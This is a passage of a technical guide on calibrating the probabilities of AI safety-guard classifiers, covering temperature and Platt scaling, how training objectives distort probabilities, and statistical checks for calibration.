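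Requiring T to be at least 1 hurts underconfident models. On one public test, Jothi's smaller model gave only 14% of its answers a confidence of 0.8 or more, and 97% of those answers were correct. Fitting such data would require a temperature below 1, which the rule forbids. Underconfidence can also make a guard block prompts that should go through. Suppose a platform blocks anything with a P(unsafe) above 0.09 because it considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm. If the right temperature is 0.7, a prompt with a raw P(unsafe) of 0.12 should be corrected to 0.055 and allowed. With T held at 1, the guard blocks it.

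The rule therefore makes most sense for small calibration splits. With several hundred mistakes in the split, a T clearly below 1 is more likely to reflect a real property of the guard than chance, and the developer can use it after checking how much T would vary between samples of data.

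## Why fine-tuning can produce calibrated probabilities, and what prevents it

Developers usually fine-tune a guard by minimising cross-entropy, which is the same as NLL. Since NLL is a proper scoring rule, a guard with the lowest possible loss on every prompt would always give the true probability, and so would be calibrated. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a practical guide to fast decision models, Roitman (2026) concludes that a model trained on such a loss learns calibrated probabilities with "no auxiliary calibration step required".

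The argument holds at the lowest possible loss, but real guards do not reach it. They train for a limited time on limited data, their architecture may be unable to express the true probabilities, and lowering the loss on training items may not lower it on new ones. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) state the guarantee only for unlimited data in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, and warn that overfitting or an unsuitable model can break it.

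An unsuitable model can be miscalibrated even with unlimited training data. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with logistic regression, which scikit-learn's user guide describes as well calibrated by default. In the paper's example, safe and unsafe items are equally common and have a single feature, x. Its values are spread evenly between −3 and 1 for safe items and between −1 and 3 for unsafe ones. An item with x below −1 is therefore certainly safe, one above 1 is certainly unsafe, and one in between has a 0.5 probability of being unsafe.

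Logistic regression has to fit one S-shaped curve to these three flat steps. The curve with the lowest cross-entropy is about σ(1.45x), which gives 0.79 at x = 0.9, where the true probability is 0.5. On average, its probabilities differ from the true ones by 12 percentage points. Logistic regression could also give every item 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated, but minimising the loss doesn't produce that solution because its cross-entropy is higher.

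### When no smooth adjustment lowers the loss

Błasiok and colleagues replace "the lowest possible loss" with a condition that a real model might meet, which is that no function applied to its output would lower its expected loss. A guard is perfectly calibrated exactly when it meets this condition. Suppose that only 60% of the items a guard scores at 0.9 are unsafe. Changing every 0.9 to 0.6 would lower the expected loss, and the change requires only the scores, not the texts. If 90% of those items are unsafe, no other number would do better. A guard can meet this condition and still give individual items scores that are far from their true probabilities.

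The theorem considers only smooth adjustments, because a neural network could hardly learn to change a prediction of 0.900 and leave 0.901 alone. These adjustments replace p with p + η(p), where the correction η(p) changes by no more than p does between any two values of p. The post-processing gap, G, is the largest reduction in expected loss that any such adjustment could achieve.

The theorem links this gap to the smooth calibration error:

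$$\text{smCE} = \sup_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-p)\,\eta(p)\bigr]$$

Here η has the same limit on its slope and takes values between −1 and 1. The formula uses the smooth pattern η that best matches the guard's errors. If a guard overstates risk by 0.2 at every probability, the best choice is η = −1 everywhere, and the smooth calibration error is 0.2. Unlike ECE, smooth calibration error does not depend on bins.

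For the Brier score, the bounds are

$$\text{smCE}^2 \le G \le 2\,\text{smCE}$$

Both bounds follow from expanding a square. Adding η(p) to p changes the expected Brier score by −2E[(y − p)η(p)] + E[η(p)²]. The second term is never negative, so the score cannot fall by more than 2 smCE. For the lower bound, let β = E[(y − p)η(p)] for any allowed η. Adding βη(p) to p then changes the score by at most −2β² + β² = −β², so the score falls by at least β².

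For cross-entropy, the adjustments apply to the logit and can change it by up to 4 in either direction. With s for a version of the smooth calibration error in which η is a function of the logit, with a slope of at most 1/4, the result is

$$2s^2 \le G \le 4s, \qquad \text{smCE} \le s$$

So if no smooth adjustment could lower a guard's NLL by more than 0.02, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.1. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the possible reduction in NLL must be at most 0.0002, a difference that is hard to detect with a few thousand items. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the constants in this bound cannot be improved.

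The theorem does not prove that fine-tuning meets its condition, and the argument that it does is informal. A network can represent a smooth adjustment to its output with a few extra layers, so training would probably have found any such adjustment that noticeably lowered the loss. Logistic regression cannot change the shape of its curve in this way. Błasiok and colleagues call the part of the argument about the optimiser speculative. The condition also concerns the loss on new items, and a guard trained for several passes over a small dataset may be close to optimal only on the items in that dataset.

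*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to language models that write their answers. A model can correct its confidence in an answer only if it can predict, before writing, how likely it is to give that answer. This is easy for a guard whose whole verdict is one token, because the token's probability is the prediction. In question-answering tests that measured confidence by sampling many answers, models without chat training were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first.

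### What a fitted temperature of 1 shows

Temperature scaling only rescales the logit z, so a fitted T of 1 does not show that a guard is calibrated. The fitted T is 1 when the mean of z(p − y) is zero on the calibration split, where p is the predicted P(unsafe) and y is the label (1 for unsafe). Calibration requires the mean of η(z)(p − y) to be close to zero for every smooth function η, but fitting T checks only η proportional to z. It does not check a constant η, for example, which tests whether the average P(unsafe) matches the share of unsafe items.

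A calibrated guard will therefore have a fitted T of 1, apart from sampling noise, but an uncalibrated guard can also have a T of 1. The logistic regression above has a best temperature of 1 because training has already chosen the best multiplier for x, yet its probabilities are still off by 12 points on average.

Real guards can also have a fitted temperature near 1 and still be miscalibrated. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) fitted temperatures to six guards from 2024, including two sizes of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1. The 8-billion-parameter version had a fitted T of 0.96, and its ECE was 0.087 both before and after scaling. The 2-billion-parameter version had a T of 1.13, and scaling raised its ECE from 0.047 to 0.056.

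### The evidence since 2017

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the image classifiers of the time were overconfident. In 2020, Desai and Durrett reported that fine-tuned text encoders were fairly well calibrated on data similar to their training data. Minderer and colleagues then compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that the newest designs were more accurate and better calibrated than the 2017 generation.

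Błasiok and colleagues attribute the change to the amount of training data. The older image classifiers fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images. Newer models are trained on so much data that lowering the training loss also lowers the loss on new data. Minderer and colleagues' results only partly support this explanation. They found that increasing one model family's pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images had no consistent effect on calibration, and they suspect that architecture matters more. However, every model in that comparison was then fine-tuned on the same 1.3 million images, which could have hidden an effect of the pretraining data.

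Geuter and colleagues fitted temperatures to four chat models used as general decision models, then fine-tuned the models with cross-entropy and fitted temperatures again. On multiple-choice questions, fine-tuning removed most of the overconfidence. T fell from the 6.0 mentioned earlier to 1.47 for Gemma 4 31B, and from 3.84 to 1.19 for Gemma 4 12B. For Qwen3.6-27B it fell from 1.38 to 1.01, which left almost nothing for temperature scaling to correct. For the small Qwen3.5-4B it fell from 1.38 to 0.86, so that model became underconfident. The questions used to fit T came from the same pool as the training data, which is the easiest case.

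### What training objectives do to the probabilities

Some common training choices would give the wrong probabilities even with a perfect optimiser. The table shows what an ideal guard would learn to output under each choice, for three true probabilities that a prompt is unsafe.

| Training objective | True 0.05 | True 0.30 | True 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, correct labels | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
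| Unsafe items count ten times | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 5% of labels flipped at random, or label smoothing with targets of 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Focal loss with γ = 2 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Reward of 1 for a correct verdict | 0 | 0 | 1 |

**Class rebalancing.** Unsafe prompts are rare in most traffic, so developers often duplicate them in the training data or give them more weight in the loss. With a weight of w, the expected loss on a prompt with true probability q is −wq log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). This is lowest when

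$$\frac{p}{1-p} = w\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Rebalancing therefore multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by w, which adds ln w to every logit, so the guard overstates risk on every prompt. If 5% of traffic is unsafe but half of the training data is, w is 19, and the guard assigns a probability of 0.5 to a prompt whose true probability of being unsafe is 0.05. Dividing the logits by a temperature cannot remove this constant offset. A later section gives the correction for a change in prevalence.

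**Wrong labels and label smoothing.** If annotators mislabel 5% of items at random, a prompt with true probability q is labeled "unsafe" with probability 0.05 + 0.9q, and training with cross-entropy fits the guard to that probability. Label smoothing deliberately has the same effect by replacing the targets 1 and 0 with, for example, 0.95 and 0.05. In both cases, the ideal guard is underconfident and its outputs stay between 0.05 and 0.95. Under the earlier rule that blocks anything above 0.09, the platform would now block a prompt with a true probability of 0.05, because the guard gives it 0.095.

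In practice, a guard model trained for many passes over its data may instead memorise the wrong labels and become overconfident. Label smoothing counteracts this, but the two effects would cancel only by luck.

**Machine-made labels.** Developers often use a large language model to label the training data. A guard trained on those labels learns the probability that the labelling model would label a prompt "unsafe". If that model flags borderline prompts that people would allow, the guard's P(unsafe) will be too high on those prompts, and a calibration split labelled by the same model will not reveal the error. Rounding the labelling model's probabilities to hard labels also makes the guard overconfident, just as fitting a temperature to majority labels does.

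The measured effects are less clear. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that earlier work identified synthetic data and instruction tuning as the main causes of poor calibration in language models. Minderer and colleagues found that image models pretrained on social-media hashtags, which are noisy labels, were worse calibrated than other models of similar accuracy. But when Geuter and colleagues replaced soft targets with hard labels, the combined score for accuracy and calibration hardly changed (−0.2 ± 2.1 points out of 100). They calculated the score after temperature scaling, which could have removed any overconfidence the hard labels caused.

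**Focal loss** multiplies −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label, by (1 − p)^γ, so that training concentrates on hard items. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore reduces the loss only slightly, and the output that minimizes the loss is underconfident. When Geuter and colleagues used focal loss to train only the output layer of a 4-billion-parameter decision model, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.193, against 0.092 with cross-entropy. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.099, which removed most of the excess over cross-entropy.

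### Training for too long

Long training causes the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues described, because the optimiser keeps raising confidence on training items the guard already gets right. Doubling a logit from 5 to 10 lowers the loss on such an item by only 0.007, but raises the loss on a new item that the guard gets wrong from 5 to 10.

Calibration can start to deteriorate while accuracy is still improving. When Geuter and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B for different numbers of steps, its accuracy score rose from 78.3 at 400 steps to 83.1 at 2,400. Its calibration score, which is based mainly on ECE, peaked at 94.2 after 1,500 steps and fell to 91.8 after 3,000, even though they refitted the temperatures at every checkpoint. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the best accuracy or F1 may therefore get one whose calibration has already started to decline. Minderer and colleagues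 saw the same trade-off in image models, which became more accurate but worse calibrated with longer pretraining.

### Verdicts after long answers

Some guards write an explanation as well as a verdict. Ordinary fine-tuning averages the loss over all tokens of the answer, so a one-token verdict in a 200-token answer gets 0.5% of the weight. If better calibration lowered the verdict's NLL by 0.02, the average would fall by only 0.0001, which a developer choosing a checkpoint by overall loss would not notice.

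Whether the verdict comes before or after the reasoning matters more. When it comes after, training with cross-entropy fits the probability of the verdict given both the prompt and the reasoning. In the training data, an explanation of why a prompt is dangerous is almost always followed by "unsafe", so the correct probability at that position is close to 1. The guard still outputs a probability close to 1 when its own reasoning is mistaken.

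Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested this in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), using three Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They sampled 64 answers per prompt on a content-moderation dataset, and the verdict token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to 99.8% of them. When they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another item that had led to the opposite label, the verdict flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and its probability was still close to 1. The verdict's probability therefore reflected how clearly the reasoning pointed to a label and was almost useless for judging whether that label was right. This probably also explains why the reasoning guard that Na examined gave verdict scores that were nearly all zero or one.

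### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model samples answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, a guard that says "unsafe" with probability p on a prompt with true probability q has an expected reward of

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - q + p\,(2q-1)$$

This is linear in p, so the best p is 1 whenever q is above 0.5 and 0 whenever q is below 0.5. For example, if a prompt has a 60% chance of being unsafe, the guard maximizes its expected reward by giving it a P(unsafe) of 1. The reward is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and it pushes the guard towards overconfidence.

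Yaldiz and colleagues compared this kind of training with supervised fine-tuning, using 500 examples from the OpenAI Moderation dataset. Their reinforcement-learning method was GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. The table gives the range across the three model sizes, in per cent. They did not train on XSTest, a second safety dataset.

| Training | Accuracy, OpenAI Moderation | ECE, OpenAI Moderation | ECE, XSTest |
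|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1–82.2 | 16.2–24.3 | 15.5–23.0 |
| Supervised, cross-entropy | 83.7–88.1 | 3.5–5.3 | 6.8–11.9 |
| GRPO | 87.8–89.0 | 10.7–12.2 | 12.2–20.2 |
| GRPO with cross-entropy on the verdict | 88.5–89.6 | 7.1–8.7 | 6.4–15.5 |

GRPO lowered ECE mainly by raising accuracy closer to the models' confidence, which stayed near 1. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the GRPO models reasoned before answering while the supervised models gave only a verdict. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the high confidence mostly to the reasoning. Nearly every sampled answer already had an extreme verdict probability, so there were almost no moderate ones to reinforce.

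Chat models have usually been through reinforcement learning before they become guards. Nakkiran and colleagues found that this stage systematically breaks calibration. In Geuter and colleagues' tests with a plain prompt, the chat versions of two Gemma 4 models were overconfident by 15 and 23 percentage points, while the confidence of the versions without chat training was within two points of their accuracy. Qwen3.5-4B showed the opposite pattern, with a nearly calibrated chat version and a base version that was overconfident by 10 points. A model's training history is therefore a reason to suspect overconfidence, but confirming it requires measuring the model's calibration.

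### Training that aims at calibration

The last row of the table shows Yaldiz and colleagues' remedy. They apply GRPO to the reasoning and a separate cross-entropy loss to the verdict token. When the sampled verdict is correct, the target is that verdict with probability 1. When it is wrong, the target is an equal split between the labels. If the guard says "unsafe" with probability p and the true probability is q, the average target for "unsafe" is

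$$p\left(q+\frac{1-q}{2}\right) + (1-p)\,\frac{q}{2} = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

Training moves p towards this average and stops only when p = q, so the method has the right objective. The method reduced GRPO's ECE by about a third without lowering its accuracy, but the model trained with supervised fine-tuning was still better calibrated on the moderation data.

Special losses may add little for guards that answer directly. Geuter and colleagues trained the output layer of their 4-billion-parameter model with the Brier score, with cross-entropy plus one of two calibration penalties, and with several other objectives. After temperature scaling, none lowered ECE by more than 0.01 compared with plain cross-entropy.

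A model that states its confidence in words needs a separate loss to calibrate that confidence. *ConfTuner* adapts the Brier score to confidence tokens, so that a model with a two-thirds chance of being right minimizes its expected loss by writing "67%". *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a general language model's stated confidence and cut its ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy barely changed (0.345 to 0.358). Neither method was developed for guard models.

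Models trained with cross-entropy can also learn probabilities from single outcomes, as the proper-scoring argument implies. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 language models to produce random numbers from specified distributions, showing them either the full distribution or only individual draws. Both methods reduced the error on new distributions by a median factor of two to four, though training on draws used about ten times as many updates. Some of the models became worse at arithmetic. For a guard, the equivalent of training on draws would be training on single annotators' votes instead of vote shares.

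Pinneri and Louizos trained guards to give the same score to different wordings of the same response, and as a side effect this improved the calibration of some guards. They generated paraphrases of each response, scored them with the guard, derived one target from the group's scores, and trained the guard to give every paraphrase that target. This training uses no safety labels, so the proper-scoring argument gives no reason to expect calibration from it. They compared it with temperature scaling on BeaverTails, a dataset of responses with human safety labels. The table shows ECE, with the fitted temperature in brackets.

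| Guard | Original | Original, scaled | After paraphrase training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.287 | 0.181 (5.0) | 0.186 | 0.120 (2.8) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.174 (5.0) | 0.182 | 0.118 (3.2) |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.047 | 0.056 (1.13) | 0.090 | 0.073 (0.75) |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.087 | 0.087 (0.96) | 0.130 | 0.045 (0.57) |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.484 | 0.322 (5.0) | 0.428 | 0.220 (5.0) |
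| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.484 | 0.385 (5.0) | 0.444 | 0.237 (5.0) |

Pinneri and Louizos conclude that paraphrase training rivals temperature scaling, with ECE reductions of up to 40%, although the largest reduction in these figures is 35%. Their comparison also puts temperature scaling at a disadvantage because the search capped T at 5.0. Four of the six original guards have a fitted T at that cap, so their best temperature was probably higher. The two ShieldGemma models have a more basic problem, since they labelled only 48% of the responses correctly.

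Paraphrase training raised the ECE of both Granite Guardian models, and their fitted temperatures fell well below 1, which means they had become underconfident. For Llama Guard, the fitted temperature fell from at least 5 to about 3. These results suggest that the training mainly lowers confidence, which helps an overconfident guard and harms one whose confidence was already about right. A temperature fitted before the training is also no longer right afterward. For example, keeping T = 5 for the retrained 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard would make it underconfident.

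## Testing whether a fine-tuned model is already calibrated

Training with cross-entropy leaves some guards calibrated and others not, so a developer has to measure calibration. Betthauser and colleagues did this for their log classifier by scoring its probabilities at T = 1 and at a fitted temperature. The five checks below need only saved logits and labels. All five are worth running, because a guard can pass the first three and still be badly wrong.

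### Choosing a tolerance first

Before testing, the developer should write down the largest calibration error acceptable for the guard's use. Otherwise, it is too easy to see the measured error and decide that it is small.

If the guard's threshold is set from the costs of its errors, the calibration tolerance can be too. Let q be an item's true probability of being unsafe. With the threshold $t = C_f/(C_f+C_m)$ from the first section, the expected cost of the wrong action is $(C_f+C_m)\,|q-t|$ higher than that of the right one. The guard takes the wrong action only if its predicted probability and q lie on opposite sides of t, so if the two never differ by more than ε, the extra cost is at most $(C_f+C_m)\,\varepsilon$ per item. For example, the platform that counts a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm could set $C_m = 10$ and $C_f = 1$, which gives a threshold of about 0.09. If it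 accepts an extra expected cost of up to 0.2 per item, the tolerance near that threshold is 0.2/11, or about 0.018.

That tolerance also sets a range for T. If the right temperature were 1.09, an item with a stated probability of 0.09 would have a true probability of about 0.108, which is just inside the tolerance. So this platform can use its guard's probabilities without temperature scaling if the right T is between about 0.91 and 1.09 and the guard has no other kind of error.

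How much error is acceptable depends on how the probabilities are used. For a team that plans reviewers' hours from the sum of P(unsafe), the average error matters. At 10,000 items a day, an average error of three percentage points makes the estimated number of unsafe items 300 too high or too low.

### Check 1: the fitted temperature and its interval

The first check is to fit T on the calibration split and see whether its 95% interval contains 1 and is narrow. The width of the interval follows from the slope formula used in fitting, which chooses the b = 1/T that makes the sum of z(p − y) zero. If the guard is calibrated, then at b = 1 each term of that sum has a mean of zero and a variance of z²p(1 − p). Write I for the total of these variances. I is also the rate at which the sum changes as b changes, so a chance error of size S in the sum moves the fitted b by about S/I. The standard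 deviation of S is √I, which gives

$$\text{SE}(b) \approx \frac{\sqrt{I}}{I} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i z_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

If every item has a confidence of 0.9, then |z| is 2.20 and each item adds 0.434 to I. With 200 items, the standard error of b is 0.107, so a calibrated guard could easily produce a b from 0.79 to 1.21, or a T from 0.83 to 1.27.

| Labelled items | 95% range of fitted T, all confidences 0.9 | 95% range of fitted T, all confidences 0.99 |
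|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.83–1.27 | 0.77–1.44 |
| 500 | 0.88–1.15 | 0.84–1.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.91–1.10 | 0.88–1.16 |
| 5,000 | 0.96–1.04 | 0.94–1.06 |

A confidence of 0.9 is close to the best case for estimating T, because z²p(1 − p) peaks at a confidence of about 0.92. Items near 0.5 add almost no information about T, since dividing a logit near zero by T hardly changes it. Very confident items add little because the guard rarely gets them wrong. At 0.99, a developer needs about twice as many items for the same precision, and the formula is unreliable for small samples. With 200 items at 0.99, there is a 13% chance of no mistakes, in which case the best-fitting T is zero.

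A fitted T close to 1 is therefore weak evidence of calibration without its interval. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) fitted temperatures to Laya, an open model that gives a probability to each of several listed answers. Laya is not a safety classifier, and its software already applies a temperature, so the fitted values are corrections to that temperature. For one type of question, with 89 items, the fitted correction was 1.03, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.41. The model's average confidence on those items was 0.67 and its accuracy was 58%, but 89 items are too few to tell whether that gap is overconfidence or chance.

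Developers usually find an interval for real data with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the calibration split, with replacement, refit T, and repeat this at least a thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the fitted values. If some resamples contain no mistakes, their T is at the lower limit of the search, and a developer should count these resamples rather than discard them.

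Resampling groups is safer than resampling single items. Suppose 1,000 items are five wordings each of 200 requests. If the guard always gets all five wordings right or all five wrong, the data contain only 200 independent outcomes, and the correct range for T is 0.83 to 1.27. Resampling single items would give too narrow a range, about 0.91 to 1.10. If the errors within a request have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is three times as large as for independent items, and the range is 0.86 to 1.19. A group bootstrap accounts for the correlation without estimating it, by drawing 200 requests with replacement and keeping all five wordings of each. The groups should be those the developer kept together when splitting the data.

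A bootstrap interval doesn't account for errors that every resample shares. For questions with twelve options, Khan and Misri's interval ran from 3.59 to 4.54. Their logged probabilities were rounded to four decimals, which left some zeros that they had to replace. Replacing them with one in a million instead of one in a billion lowered the fitted value from 4.20 to 2.84, a change larger than the width of the interval.

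A coarse grid adds another error. Jothi's eight-value grid returned exactly 1.0 for several question types. The loss is close to a parabola in b near its minimum, so this grid will usually select 1.0 when the best value is anywhere from about 0.92 to 1.09. That range uses up nearly all of the platform's tolerance before any sampling noise. With 200 items at a confidence of 0.9, the grid would still select 1.0 almost one time in five for a guard that needed a T of 1.2. Khan and Misri used steps of 8%, chosen to be finer than the sampling noise in their estimates. A reported 1.0 from a coarse grid is therefore a reason to ask for the logits.

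Mattei and Loureiro write that medical researchers still use versions of Cox's test of b = 1, and that b = 1 implies perfect calibration. The second claim is true only if a wrong multiplier is the only fault the guard can have. In general, a narrow interval for b around 1 shows only that no single temperature would improve the guard's probabilities by much.

### Check 2: NLL before and after scaling

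The second check compares NLL on the test split at T = 1 and at the fitted T. If the guard is calibrated, the fitted T differs from 1 only by chance, and using it raises the expected NLL by about 1/(2n) for n calibration items, or 0.0005 for 1,000 items. A clear fall in NLL is therefore evidence that the guard was miscalibrated and that the fitted temperature helps on held-out items.

The difference in NLL is small even when the correction matters. For example, if a guard gives every label a confidence of 0.9 and is right 86.2% of the time, the correct T is 1.2, and scaling lowers its NLL from 0.409 to 0.402. On 1,000 test items, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about zero to 0.015, so a developer could easily miss a real error of four percentage points. The comparison must at least be paired, by subtracting the two losses for each item before resampling the groups. Separate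 intervals for the two NLLs would be too wide to show the difference, because most of the variation in loss comes from which items are hard and is the same at both temperatures.

When there are too few labels for separate splits, a developer can reuse them. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan et al., 2026), a benchmark for general decision models, fits the temperature T on half of the items and scores it on the other half. It treats the fit as invalid if the model gets every item in the first half right. Khan and Misri use five folds, so each item's probability comes from a temperature fitted on the four folds that don't contain it.

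The average can also hide a source for which scaling makes calibration worse. Betthauser and colleagues fitted one temperature for all of their log sources. It lowered NLL on the Spirit logs from 0.079 to 0.058. On the Thunderbird logs, where the probabilities were already good, it raised NLL from 0.026 to 0.029 and ECE from 0.008 to 0.017.

Passing this check means only that temperature scaling would help little. Temperature scaling is one of the smooth adjustments in Błasiok and colleagues' condition for calibration, so the next step is to try others.

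### Check 3: the offset

Platt scaling adds an offset c to the scaled logit:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma(az + c)$$

The slope a corresponds to 1/T. At the best fit, the sum of z(p − y) is zero, as before. The sum of p − y is also zero, so the average P(unsafe) equals the share of unsafe items. If a is close to 1 and c is close to 0, the guard's predicted risks have the right average and the right spread. This check detects the constant offset that class rebalancing adds. A later section gives an example in which a fitted T of 1 hides errors in opposite directions for the two classes.

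The offset, c, also needs an interval. With 1,000 items, all at a confidence of 0.9 and half scored as unsafe, the standard error of c is 0.105, which gives a 95% range of ±0.21. Shifting the logit by that much in either direction would move a stated probability of 0.09 to between 0.075 and 0.110, which is about the tolerance derived earlier. If the guard scores 90% of the items as safe, the range is two-thirds wider, because a change in the slope can then partly compensate for a change in the offset. An offset caused by rebalancing is usually much larger than these ranges. Giving unsafe items double weight in training shifts every logit by ln 2, or 0.69, which even 200 balanced items would usually be enough to detect.

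Two mistakes are common. The first is fitting to the confidence of the chosen answer, when the fit must use the signed logit z for "unsafe". Khan and Misri fitted Platt scaling to that confidence, which suits a model with many options, but for a guard it would mix flagged and passed items and cancel the offset. The second is fitting on data with too few errors. A slope in the hundreds or thousands is a sign of this. Khan and Misri saw a slope of 79,820 from a standard fitting method on one small group, and limiting the size of each step prevented it.

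The calibration split must also have the same share of unsafe items as the traffic. Many safety benchmarks are half unsafe by design, and an offset of zero on such a benchmark would be wrong for traffic in which 5% of items are unsafe.

A guard can pass all three checks, even with unlimited data, and still be badly calibrated. The miscalibrated logistic regression in the previous section would pass. Its best slope is exactly 1, and its best offset is exactly 0 because the example is symmetrical.

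Isotonic regression can find errors of this kind. It adjusts the guard's probabilities using the best-fitting function of any shape that never decreases. *Calibration battery composition* (2026), a partly superseded design note for a prompt-injection detector, compares raw, temperature-scaled and isotonic probabilities for this reason. If isotonic regression does much better than temperature scaling on the test split, the guard has an error that one multiplier cannot fix. The comparison is meaningless on the data used for fitting. Khan and Misri's isotonic maps had an average ECE of 0.000 on the items they were fitted to and 0.108 on held-out items.

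### Check 4: reliability diagrams by category, language and source

A reliability diagram shows which predicted probabilities are miscalibrated. For the logistic regression, it would show the observed frequency staying near 0.5 while P(unsafe) rose from about 0.2 to 0.8. Each point should have a confidence interval, because a point based on 20 items is very uncertain. If 18 of the 20 are unsafe, the 95% interval for the true share is 68% to 99%.

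The developer should draw the diagram for the whole test split and then for each harm category, language and data source, because errors in opposite directions cancel when the data are pooled. Laya's ECE looked acceptable at 0.073 on all 1,065 items, but Laya was overconfident by 22 points on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 5 points on questions with three to five. Khan and Misri found that fitting a single temperature to all the items raised ECE to 0.173, while fitting a separate temperature for each question type lowered it to 0.039. Even within one question type, the gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from −22 points on Japanese items to +15 points on Arabic ones.

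Calibration can also vary across tasks and test sets, so a single overall figure for a model may describe none of them well. Sharma and colleagues found that Jev, a commercial decision model, was underconfident on all of their main questions about support tickets and phishing emails, but overconfident on a further task that asked for the intent behind prompts sent to a guard. Jothi's smaller model had an ECE of 0.024 to 0.034 on five of six tests and 0.170 on the sixth.

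Slices have to be defined by topic rather than harm category, because many safety datasets assign a harm category only to unsafe items. A diagram for the "weapons" category would then contain only unsafe items, and the guard's probabilities would always look too low. A slice by topic would also include harmless questions about weapons. For the same reason, a slice must not depend on the true label. Suppose a calibrated guard gives a P(unsafe) of 0.8 to 100 items and 80 are unsafe. It is wrong on all 20 safe items with a confidence of 0.8, so its ECE on safe items is 0.8. Hu reports ECE by true label for general-purpose models used as moderators, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. Those figures clearly show that the model flags too much, but they do not measure calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated guard can score above zero on them.

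Among 20 small slices checked with 95% intervals, at least one will probably look miscalibrated by chance. For a small slice, the most useful number is the average P(unsafe) minus the share of unsafe items. Its sign shows whether the probabilities should be lowered or raised, and it does not require splitting the data into bins. With 100 items at a confidence of 0.9, its standard error is three percentage points, so a difference of more than about six points would fall outside the 95% range for a calibrated slice.

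Reliability diagrams are also harder to use when unsafe items are rare. If 95% of traffic scores close to zero, bins with equal numbers of items will nearly all lie there, and a single bin may cover everything from 0.05 to 1. The diagram then shows almost nothing about calibration in the range where the guard blocks text. It helps to label extra items with scores near the threshold, and to weight them by their true share of traffic when computing overall figures.

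### Check 5: ECE against what chance would produce

ECE is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated guard, because the observed frequency in each bin varies by chance and ECE counts every deviation as positive. Suppose 200 items with confidence near 0.9 are split into ten bins of 20. The observed accuracy in each bin has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/20}$, or 0.067, and an average absolute deviation of about 0.05, which is also the expected ECE. About one perfect guard in twenty would score above 0.07. The expected ECE falls to 0.024 with 1,000 items and 0.011 with 5,000.

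A developer can use simulation to estimate the ECE that a guard would show by chance if it were calibrated. The developer keeps the guard's probabilities, replaces each label with a random one that is "unsafe" with the probability the guard gave that item, and computes ECE, repeating this many times. Sharma and colleagues average 200 such simulations and report the ratio of the real ECE to that average. By their account, a calibrated model has a ratio of 1 on average and up to about 1.5 by chance. Most of the models and questions they tested had higher ratios, often several times higher. Khan and Misri instead compare the real ECE with the 95th percentile of the simulated values. That percentile was 0.05 for a group of 681 items and 0.20 for a group of 25, so the smaller group's ECE of 0.15 was not evidence of miscalibration.

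*Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, turns the same simulation into a significance test, in which the p-value is the share of simulated ECEs above the real one. *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) reports that a related method, consistency resampling, rejected calibrated models too often in earlier experiments. Grouped data also cause too many rejections, because independent random labels vary less than real labels shared by five wordings. Using one random number for all the items in a group corrects for this and, if anything, makes the test conservative.

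**Bins.** Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale evenly, while equal-mass bins each hold the same number of items. When most confidences are above 0.9, equal-width bins put most items in the top bin. That reduces noise (to about 0.017 if all 200 items share a bin) but lets errors within the bin cancel. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) compared the two on data simulated from three image-classification benchmarks, and equal-mass bins gave estimates consistently closer to the true error. It also proposes choosing the number of bins from the data, on the assumption that accuracy should rise with confidence. This method helped most with small samples. On real models, the choice of bins often makes little difference. Laya's average ECE stayed between 0.133 and 0.156 across the five binning rules Khan and Misri tried, and Hu's ranking of moderators was the same with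 either kind of bin. For the main ECE figures, Hu pooled about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, because using only about 200 from each would have biased the estimates upwards.

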